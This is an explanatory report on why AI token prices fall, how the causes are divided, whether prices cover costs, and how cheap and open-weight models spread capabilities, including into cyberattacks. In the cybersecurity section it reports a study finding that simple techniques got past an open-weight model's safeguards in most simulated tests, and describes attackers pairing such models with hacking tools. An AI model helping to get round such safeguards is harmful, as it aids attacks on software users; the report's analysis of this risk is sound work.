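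Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 40 gigabytes in total. It runs on a chip that costs $3.60 an hour to run and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so the chip can read the whole model 100 times a second. The table applies three common savings to this example, one after another.

| Change | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 100 | $10.00 |
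| 50 requests at once | 5,000 | $0.20 |
| Parameters of 4 bits instead of 8 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| A model with 10 billion parameters | 40,000 | $0.025 |

The largest saving comes from batching, which means serving many customers with each pass through the model. Batching requires enough customers at the same time, since a half-empty batch costs almost as much as a full one. The example leaves out two other limits. The chip must still do the arithmetic for every request, and each conversation needs its own memory, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

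Lower precision means rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. The chip then has less to fetch, but too much rounding makes the answers worse.

The last row assumes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output. This lowers the cost at a fixed score only if the small model reaches that score.

A mixture-of-experts design divides a model into parts and uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) counts this as an 18-fold reduction in computation. That figure is too generous, because it compares DeepSeek-V3 with an ordinary "dense" model of the same size, and a dense model of the same quality would probably be smaller.

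Mixture-of-experts designs also don't suit every model. Among the open-weight models in *The Price of Progress*, dense ones were cheaper at low scores on GPQA Diamond but stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%, and mixture-of-experts models were the best value at higher scores. Gundlach's team suggests that each expert needs a minimum size to be useful. The mixture-of-experts models were also often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

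Speculative decoding uses the fact that a model can check several tokens in one pass but can write only one. A small, cheap model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts them up to the first one it disagrees with, which it replaces. If the small model drafts k tokens and each is right with probability p, the expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

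With four drafted tokens and p = 0.8, each pass of the large model yields an average of 3.4 tokens. If drafting each token costs 5% as much as a pass of the large model, this cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 2.8 compared with writing one token at a time.

Providers can charge less for repeated text because they cache it, meaning they store their earlier processing of the text instead of redoing it. This matters most for coding agents, which work through a programming task in many steps and resend the whole conversation at each step. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the price of cached text by 75% when it replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and left its other token prices unchanged. Woolf (2026) calculates in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use for coding, because cached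 text accounts for 96% to 99% of token spending.

That calculation is correct only if the 97% is a share of spending. If cached text is instead 97% of the tokens, with 2.5% new input and 0.5% output, a million tokens would have cost $1.47 before the cut and $0.74 after it, a saving of about half.

Companies seldom publish how much each technique has saved them, so researchers have to infer the causes from prices. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5.5 needs less computation to serve than Opus 5, but gave no figure. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek's V4 models use 27% as much computing power as the previous generation, according to a technician at another Chinese AI company.

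### Dividing the fall among its causes

*The Price of Progress* treats the fall in price as a product of three factors:

annual factor = algorithms × hardware × competition

Gundlach's team estimated the contribution of algorithms using only open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The team estimated how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score fell for these models, then divided that rate by a published trend in the price of AI chips. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithms. To estimate the effect of competition, they divided the rate of decline for proprietary models by the rate for open-weight ones.

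The table shows what this implies if hardware improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, close to the 41% annual improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips. Shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Total annual factor | Algorithms (3) | Hardware (1.4) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 21% | 11% (a factor of 1.2) |
| 10 | 48% | 15% | 38% (a factor of 2.4) |
| 13 | 43% | 13% | 44% (a factor of 3.1) |

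The first two rows show the range in *The Price of Progress*. The last row uses Epoch AI's rate, which comes from other benchmarks and a longer period, so its remainder is only a rough estimate. The remainder includes falling margins and any technical progress that proprietary developers made but open-weight developers did not.

Several of the method's assumptions are open to question. "Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and competition, so it includes better training data. Hosts that answer faster also charge more because they run smaller batches. To reduce this problem, the team used the cheapest host for each model, but conceded to a reader that many prices still reflect a preference for speed. Hosts may not buy new chips as fast as the published trend implies.

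The team's 2025 analysis compared prices on a single date, which avoided the hardware problem. All hosts were using 2025 chips, so a newer model could be cheaper than an older one of equal quality only because of better algorithms or lower margins. In one version, which followed the cheapest open-weight models in each band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of the MMLU knowledge test, prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. A regression on all the models gave only three- to fourfold a year. The threefold rate for algorithms is therefore near the bottom of the team's estimates.

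As outside support, *The Price of Progress* cites an experiment that measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on the same hardware between 2023 and 2025. If that figure covers two full years, the yearly gain was only about 1.8-fold.

Du attributes 103.7% of the cost reduction to technology and −0.9% to chips. The method treats AI output as the product of chips, labour and energy, multiplied by a technology term. That term is a residual, so it includes everything the measured inputs do not explain. A share above 100% means that, by Du's measure, inputs became slightly more expensive.

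The negative contribution from chips is hard to accept, because the computing power a dollar buys rose by about half each year from 2023 to 2025. A calculation could produce this result if it included the rising price of chips but not their greater speed.

The residual also includes changes in profit margins, subsidies and data errors, so it does not isolate technology. Du's results suggest that margins changed a great deal. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. Du also finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens, and interprets it as the start of a decline driven by competition. If competition drove the decline, part of the residual is not innovation. The evidence for the break is weaker than its p-value of 0.005 suggests, because Du tried many dates and kept the one with the highest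 test statistic.

Du's price trends also fit poorly, accounting for 19% of the variation in prices among cheap models, 31% in the middle tier and 3% among flagship models. Part of the problem may be that Du defines the tiers by price. A flagship model costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes much cheaper drops out of the tier, which makes flagship prices look more stable than they are.

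### Whether prices cover costs

A company's price, cost and margin are related by

price = cost / (1 − margin)

Cutting the margin from 80% to 40% lowers the price to a third of what it was, even if the cost stays the same. A company that sells at a loss has a negative margin, and investors pay the difference. A subsidy that stays at the same percentage doesn't change how fast prices fall, so it would have to grow every year to make AI seem to be getting cheaper faster than it is.

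OpenAI's accounts for 2025 provide the best evidence that investors have been subsidising AI. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. To cover those costs with the same sales volume, OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6 times as high. That figure overstates the subsidy to inference, because the costs include developing new models. Even so, prices falling 13-fold a year would drop by a factor of 2.6 in only about four and a half months.

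Anthropic's accounts look quite different. The company published them in October 2026 in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this figure had risen to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing costs were $5.6 billion.

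Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. This figure excludes the cost of shares given to employees and some other charges. With those included, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $700 million. That is a little over 4% of revenue, so prices about 4% higher would have covered all costs, including training new models. About 80% of revenue came from customers who pay by usage.

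The margin on inference alone is less certain. If Anthropic had used all its computing in the second quarter to serve customers, the gross margin after computing costs would have been 52%. Part of the computing went to training and research, so the true figure should be higher, unless other costs of serving customers are large. Estimates vary widely:

- Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put the gross margin for that quarter at about 44%.
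- Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, takes a much higher figure from the filing.

An 85% margin is possible if it counts only the computing that serves paying customers. At that margin, serving them would have cost about $1.7 billion in the second quarter, and the other $3.9 billion spent on computing would have gone to training, research and other uses.

By the third quarter, revenue had fallen to 1.72 times computing costs. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic blamed the drop on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

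These costs may not reflect what computing is worth. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that some companies finance Anthropic, sell it computing power and distribute its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the Claude models to their own cloud customers, and these sales bring in over two fifths of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company. A supplier that owns part of its customer may have reasons to charge less than the market price. If it did, the subsidy would appear in the accounts as a low cost.

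Subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the fall in prices. Independent hosts of open-weight models have less reason to subsidize them because they have no model of their own to promote, yet Gundlach's team found that hosts such as DeepInfra and Cerebras often charged much less than the models' developers. Prices for open-weight models have also fallen at least threefold a year, and if subsidies were responsible, competing hosts would have had to accept larger percentage losses every year.

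Individual prices can still be below cost. An industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity alone. Taken literally, that would leave almost nothing to pay for the chips, so either the insider exaggerated or DeepSeek was selling at a loss. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du attributes the difference to market power and high margins at DeepSeek's rivals, arguing that nobody could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were expensive to produce. That argument assumes that DeepSeek made a profit.

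OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% five weeks after announcing the model in June 2026. The cost of running Luna is very unlikely to have fallen fivefold in that time, so either the first price included a large margin or the second was below cost. A price list cannot show which, as PitchBook notes about price cuts in general.

### Why costs fall more slowly as a score ages

In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year after two years. If the logarithm of the yearly factor declines linearly between those values, the cost falls about 350-fold over the two years. That is about 16 times the 22-fold fall that a steady rate of 4.7-fold per year would produce.

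Their explanation is that competition removes an early premium. For that to account for the whole factor of 16, the first developer's margin would have to start at about 94% and fall to zero. Eliminating an 85% margin would lower the price only 6.7-fold, or about two thirds of the extra decline on a logarithmic scale. The rest would have to come from quick technical savings, such as distilling a new model into a smaller one soon after its release.

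Some evidence supports the idea of a premium. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), though customers may simply prefer better models. OpenAI's prices are a clearer example. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of those prices, and Woolf found the two models comparable in use.

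The later rate of 4.7-fold a year is close to what algorithms and hardware alone would produce. Multiplying the threefold gain from algorithms by 1.4 or 1.5 for chips gives 4.2 to 4.5. The match is what one would expect if the premium had disappeared after two years, leaving only technical progress, though it may be partly luck because the figures come from different data.

If the cost of reaching a score falls more slowly only because the score is older, the average rate of decline can stay high as long as developers keep reaching new scores. If they stopped, all the scores would get older, and the average rate would fall to 4.7-fold or less within about two years.

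A slowdown over time, by contrast, would also affect new scores. The evidence for one is mixed. Du's measure of the best quality available for a given price improved fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% in the following year. However, the measure's 2026 value depends on only two of the 318 models Du examined, both tiny and priced at one cent per million tokens, so it is weak evidence about capable models. Zhu's index of token prices at constant quality was flat from January to July 2026, but in August CatalystNeuro found that the cost per task at a given capability was falling faster than before.

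### Prices in 2026

Token prices rose early in 2026 and then fell sharply. According to Global Times, Chinese companies began cutting prices before American ones. DeepSeek reduced the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, and in June the cloud company Tencent halved its price for MiniMax-M3, another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their cuts between July and September. The table, from Woolf's timeline, gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

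| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (for three months) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
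| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |

Luna's input price fell tenfold and its output price 12-fold in under three months. Woolf attributes the cuts partly to rivalry between the two companies and partly to how easily customers can switch models. According to OpenAI's own chart, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the 80% cut.

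Indexes of what customers pay per token fell too. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that an index from the data company Silicon Data had dropped 54% by October from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens. An index from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, was down 48% from a February peak of $1.22. These declines equal annual log rates of about 1.9 and 1.0, or prices falling by factors of roughly 7 and 2.7 a year. Measuring from the peaks exaggerates both rates.

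Neither index holds quality constant, and both fall when customers switch to cheaper models or when agents reuse more cached text. According to Ramp data in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. That shift alone would have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if all other tokens had been free. Since the start of August, the average price paid had fallen 38% for OpenAI's customers and 22% for Anthropic's. Price cuts, caching and switching among models within the frontier and non-frontier groups must therefore account for much of the fall.

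Open-weight models had little direct effect on these customers, since only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. Their indirect effect may have been larger, because they gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to cut prices. Total spending by Ramp's customers also stopped rising in August and September, although they used more tokens each month.

### What could sustain or stop the fall

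Some of the savings have clear limits. Reducing parameters from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data a chip must fetch to a quarter, and going down to 1 bit could cut it at most fourfold again. Batching stops helping once chips are fully busy. Margins can shrink only so far, since a company with an 85% margin could cut its price 6.7-fold before making a loss. If the market price fell 13-fold a year, it would fall that much in about nine months.

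Shorter answers have also contributed, but on some tests there is little room left to save this way. At Luna's launch price, reading a 200-token question from GPQA Diamond would cost $0.0002. That is half of Luna's cost per question when it scored 75%, so cutting the answer to a single token would save less than half. A larger decline at that score would require cheaper tokens.

Distillation can continue as long as developers produce better large models for small ones to imitate. Gundlach's team also expected further gains from model designs that generate several tokens at once and chips made specifically for inference. In their 2025 data, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for high-scoring models, which suggested that developers had not yet made full use of existing techniques.

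Rising computing prices could work against these gains. Chips have become cheaper per unit of computing power over the long run, but demand can outrun supply, as it did in the third quarter, when Anthropic paid high prices for short-term computing. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year by late 2026. If several developers expand at that pace, they will compete for the same chips and memory.

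A shortage of customers would at first push prices down. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them, while its customers can leave at any time. A company with idle capacity it has already paid for gains from any sale that covers the running cost, so prices could fall even if costs did not. Such prices would not pay for the next generation of data centres, and prices could rise again once demand caught up with the existing ones.

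## What falling costs do to the spread of a capability

Proliferation is growth in the number and variety of actors who can use a capability. A falling price encourages it, but an actor also needs the skill to use the technology, the necessary materials and infrastructure, legal permission and a willing supplier. Any of these can remain hard to get even after the price has fallen sharply.

Suppose 100,000 organisations want to use an industrial process, 2,000 of them have trained staff, and only 50 of those can afford it. If the price falls until everyone can afford it, the number of users rises from 50 to 2,000. Even a further tenfold price cut adds no users until more organisations have trained staff. Limited supply can also hold back the spread of a capability, even if the price is low. American penicillin output soared in 1944, but the army took most of it, and civilian hospitals had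 to share the rest no matter how much they could pay.

### Supercomputers and export limits

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers because weapons designers and code-breakers could use them. Exporters needed a government licence for any machine above a performance limit, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Rules that took effect in 1996 set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and at 2,000 for military buyers there. The government then kept raising the limit.

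| Year | Limit for civilian buyers in these countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, a log rate of 0.55 a year. This was roughly as fast as the cost of computation fell between 1995 and 2006, which Nordhaus found was a log rate of 0.61 a year. At that rate, a machine that cost $1 million in 1996 would have cost about $26,000 in 2002. Had the 1996 limit stayed in place, it would soon have covered ordinary office equipment. In 1999 Apple was already selling a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that was fast enough to come under the American rules, and the company boasted about this in its advertisements.

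Universities, companies and eventually households gained access to computing performance that governments had treated as strategic only a few years earlier. Limits on single machines also did not stop buyers from linking many small, unrestricted ones into a cluster.

The skill to use the computers spread more slowly than the computers themselves. A weapons laboratory also needed simulation programs, physicists to write them, and data from real tests to check the results. Chip factories remained scarce too, and governments could control them more easily than computers. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, from shipping one to a Chinese manufacturer. That restriction had to cover only one seller, whereas export limits on computers had to cover many firms whose products improved every year.

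### Reading and writing DNA

The cost of sequencing a genome began to fall sharply in late 2007, though the cost of interpreting one fell more slowly. Within about seven years, sequencing had spread from a few large centres to individual laboratories. In 2014 the British company Oxford Nanopore began supplying a handheld sequencer, with a starter kit for about $1,000. Scientists took these devices to Guinea in 2015 to track the Ebola epidemic. By 2022 laboratories around the world had shared more than ten million coronavirus genomes.

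Writing DNA did not spread the way reading it did. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome of about 1.08 million bases. The work had taken some 15 years and about $40 million. At the NHGRI centres' costs in October 2009, reading a genome of that length 30 times over would have cost about $25. Much of the $40 million paid for inventing methods that later teams could reuse, so the comparison exaggerates the lasting gap between the costs of reading and writing DNA. But it still shows that much of the difficulty was not the price of DNA. One missing base in an essential gene held up the project for about three months until the team found it.

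A laboratory that can afford synthetic DNA still needs practice to grow living cells, keep them free of contamination and diagnose failed experiments. Laboratories usually order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies instead of making them. Since 2009 a group of the largest suppliers has voluntarily checked its customers and the sequences they order. Nobody can make a comparable check on the DNA a laboratory reads once the laboratory has its own sequencer.

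An AI model is closer to the sequencer than to the synthetic genome. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and general-purpose computers can run the model. What someone can do with the output still depends on the field, because a working program is ready to use, while a laboratory protocol has to be carried out in a laboratory.

### The access effect and the performance effect

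Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how cheaper computation can spread a capability without helping small developers to catch up. Their model concerns the cost of training a model, not of running one. It writes performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training computation, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Together they determine what the paper calls compute efficiency, and a gain in it has two effects:

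- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so every actor can do more than before, including the richest.

A simplified version with numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a model's performance depends only on the training budget multiplied by compute efficiency, and that efficiency grows at a log rate r. If the leading developer spends i_L and a smaller one spends i_S, the smaller one reaches the leader's current performance after

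delay = ln(i_L / i_S) / r

Pilz and colleagues cite a company's claim to have matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the training cost, a decline of about 3.2-fold a year. If costs fell threefold a year, a developer with $1 million could match a $100 million model after 4.2 years, and an individual with $10,000 could do so after 8.4 years. But after those 4.2 years, the leader could also spend another $100 million to train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

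In this version the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. Pilz and colleagues argue that the gap has widened in practice because leaders keep some of their best methods secret and increase their budgets, which they had been doubling every two years. If the leader in the example spends $200 million two years later, the developer with $1 million needs 4.8 years to match that model instead of 4.2.

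A richer developer's lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then richer developers have had almost nothing to gain by improving them, so smaller developers can catch up. Where the value comes from beating an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead can be worth a great deal.

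Similar effects apply to running a finished model. When the cost of reaching a given score falls, a small firm can afford a task that only a large one could afford before. The large firm can run many more copies of the same model or pay for the best available one, whose cost per test has been rising. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this extra computing power could help defenders even after attackers have models of the same quality.

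The paper at first assumes that each actor can use only the AI models it has trained, which makes the delays long, but it later drops this assumption. A company can sell access to its model over the internet, which lets customers with little money use the model while the company keeps control of it. It can also publish the parameters, but then it can no longer charge for the model or withdraw it. Open-weight releases have shortened the delay from years to months.

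### How far open-weight models are behind

The lag of open-weight models is the time between a proprietary model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag with an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models over time. Raschka compared an open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model that had scored at least as high.

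On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The 93-day lag depends partly on when Raschka measured it. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The lag at release is a better measure of how long a capability was available only from companies that could restrict it.

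| What the test measures | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General capability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
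| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| General capability, models that fit on a consumer graphics card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | a year or less |

Most of Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models* page, which collects its findings. The cybersecurity estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, so the lag may have changed. The other cybersecurity estimate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two earlier open-weight models with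 proprietary ones that performed similarly.

The lag in cybersecurity shrank from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, but the lag in general capability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

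Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would close a lag of 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling for proprietary models, in about 11 months. But the lags Raschka reports are irregular, so the rates may not hold.

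The estimated lag for a single model also depends on the choice of test. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was five months behind one group of proprietary models with comparable results and eight or nine months behind another. All these estimates measure the lag from a proprietary model's public release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the full lag longer.

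### Downloading a model and running it

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill about 550 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each. The largest consumer graphics cards hold about 32 gigabytes. Most users therefore rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model. A host can refuse a customer, but that customer can go to another host or rent chips directly.

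Smaller models remove that dependence. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best models that run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' earlier results within a year. Epoch AI concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which came from general measures such as the GPQA and MMLU exams and users' votes on chatbot answers. A small model that does well on those may still fail at long tasks in which one early mistake ruins the result. The finding is also more than a year old, and newer models may have lengthened or shortened the lag.

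Local models increase both the number and the variety of users. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Such uses can exist even if no large company expects to profit from them.

The capacity to run AI models on a large scale remains concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even when a model is free to download, a government or company with more chips can run more copies of it and get more work from it.

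### What attackers have done with cheap models

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence on misuse because AI can do much of the work without materials or a laboratory. It also has a documented case in which one company held back a capability and others later released something similar.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, Z.ai had published the parameters of GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models.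 Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, produced the study. A US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

The head start therefore lasted about five months. Its value depended on how many of the vulnerabilities the software's makers could fix, and how quickly the fixes reached users. In October, Epoch AI tested the risk of that delay by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox. The controlled test showed that a published fix can help attackers until users receive the update.

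Evidence from real attacks followed in November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that advises organisations on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined freely available hacking software, which security professionals had written to test their own defences, with cheap open models or with access to proprietary models from illegal resellers. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before.

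None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easier to detect, although later tools may be stealthier. AI had lowered the cost of searching many organisations for mistakes that attackers already knew how to exploit, which spread an old capability to more people and on a larger scale.

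It is unclear how much of the rise came from open-weight models, because resellers of proprietary models also contributed. The timing is also uncertain. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, published three weeks earlier, Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. Victims may notice or report break-ins late, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict.

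Defenders have also sped up. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, which runs on most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered earlier views after a wave of serious disclosures in October, and guessed that efforts to fix software had accelerated out of public view. Lambert read reports of overworked emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. David Chismon of the NCSC expected attackers to benefit more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

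### How long a $10,000 task stays expensive

Suppose that an AI model can complete some task today for $10,000, and that the capability becomes a concern, or an opportunity, when the cost reaches $10. The cost has to fall 1,000-fold, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91. At a steady log rate r, the time needed is

t = 6.91 / r

If the cost fell 13-fold a year (r = 2.57) from December 2026, it would drop from $10,000 to $10 in 2.7 years, by the summer of 2029. At fivefold a year, the same drop would take 4.3 years, until the spring of 2031. At a log rate of 0.51, or about 1.7-fold a year, it would take 13.5 years, until the middle of 2040.

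Epoch AI's 13-fold rate and the fivefold rate from *The Price of Progress* both track the cost of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's 0.51 tracks the list price of tokens at constant quality. None of them measures the price of a completed task.

The faster rates apply to a user who will switch to whichever model does the job most cheaply, as a hobbyist or a criminal might. A company that has approved only a few suppliers may see a rate closer to 0.51. If it stayed with one unchanged model and the price kept falling by 7% a year, it would wait about a century.

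The cost of reaching a given score also falls more slowly the longer ago models first reached it, so new and old capabilities need separate projections. Suppose that a model has only just reached the required level, and that the log rate of decline falls steadily over two years from Roodman and Bye's initial rate (75-fold a year) to their later one (4.7-fold a year), then stays there. The cost reaches $10 after 2.7 years, the same as at a steady 13-fold a year, but it falls faster early on, dropping below $1,000 after seven months instead of 11. If models had reached the capability two years ago, the cost would fall 4.7-fold a year from the start and take 4.5 years to reach $10.

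The decline could also slow for every capability at once. Suppose the cost falls 13-fold in the first year and the log rate halves each year after that. The total fall then stays below 13^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 13², or 169-fold, so the cost approaches $59 and never reaches $10. With the same first-year fall, the cost eventually reaches $10 only if the log rate shrinks by less than about 37% a year.

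| Assumption | Years to reach $10 | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 2.7 | $2,770 | $59 | $0.03 |
| Fivefold a year | 4.3 | $4,470 | $400 | $3.20 |
| Log rate of 0.51 | 13.5 | $7,750 | $3,610 | $780 |
| New score, slowing from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years | 2.7 | $1,370 | $28 | $0.27 |
| Two-year-old score, 4.7-fold a year | 4.5 | $4,610 | $450 | $4.40 |
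| 13-fold in the first year, log rate halving each year | never | $2,770 | $213 | $69 |

The three-cent figure depends on an unbroken 13-fold decline for five years, about two years longer than the direct record, so it should not be taken as a forecast.

Other costs can matter more than any of these rates. If $500 of the original $10,000 pays for materials or for a person to check the work, a 1,000-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total only about 20-fold, to about $510. Failed attempts would also add to the cost.

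### How much time that leaves

Open-weight models have lagged proprietary ones by about two to seven months, so the parameters would probably become public before the task became cheap. In the table, the task costs between $1,370 and $7,750 after six months. Criminal groups and governments can afford that, but few people would spend it out of curiosity. Casual users may therefore arrive years after the developer loses control.

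Defenders can do the most before a model's parameters become public. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can give defenders early access, as Anthropic did, and software makers can use the time to fix the flaws defenders find. The Firefox test suggests that software makers should also shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. If costs fall 13-fold a year, an attack that costs $1,000 in October 2026 would cost about $77 a year later. If they fall fivefold a year, it would cost $200.

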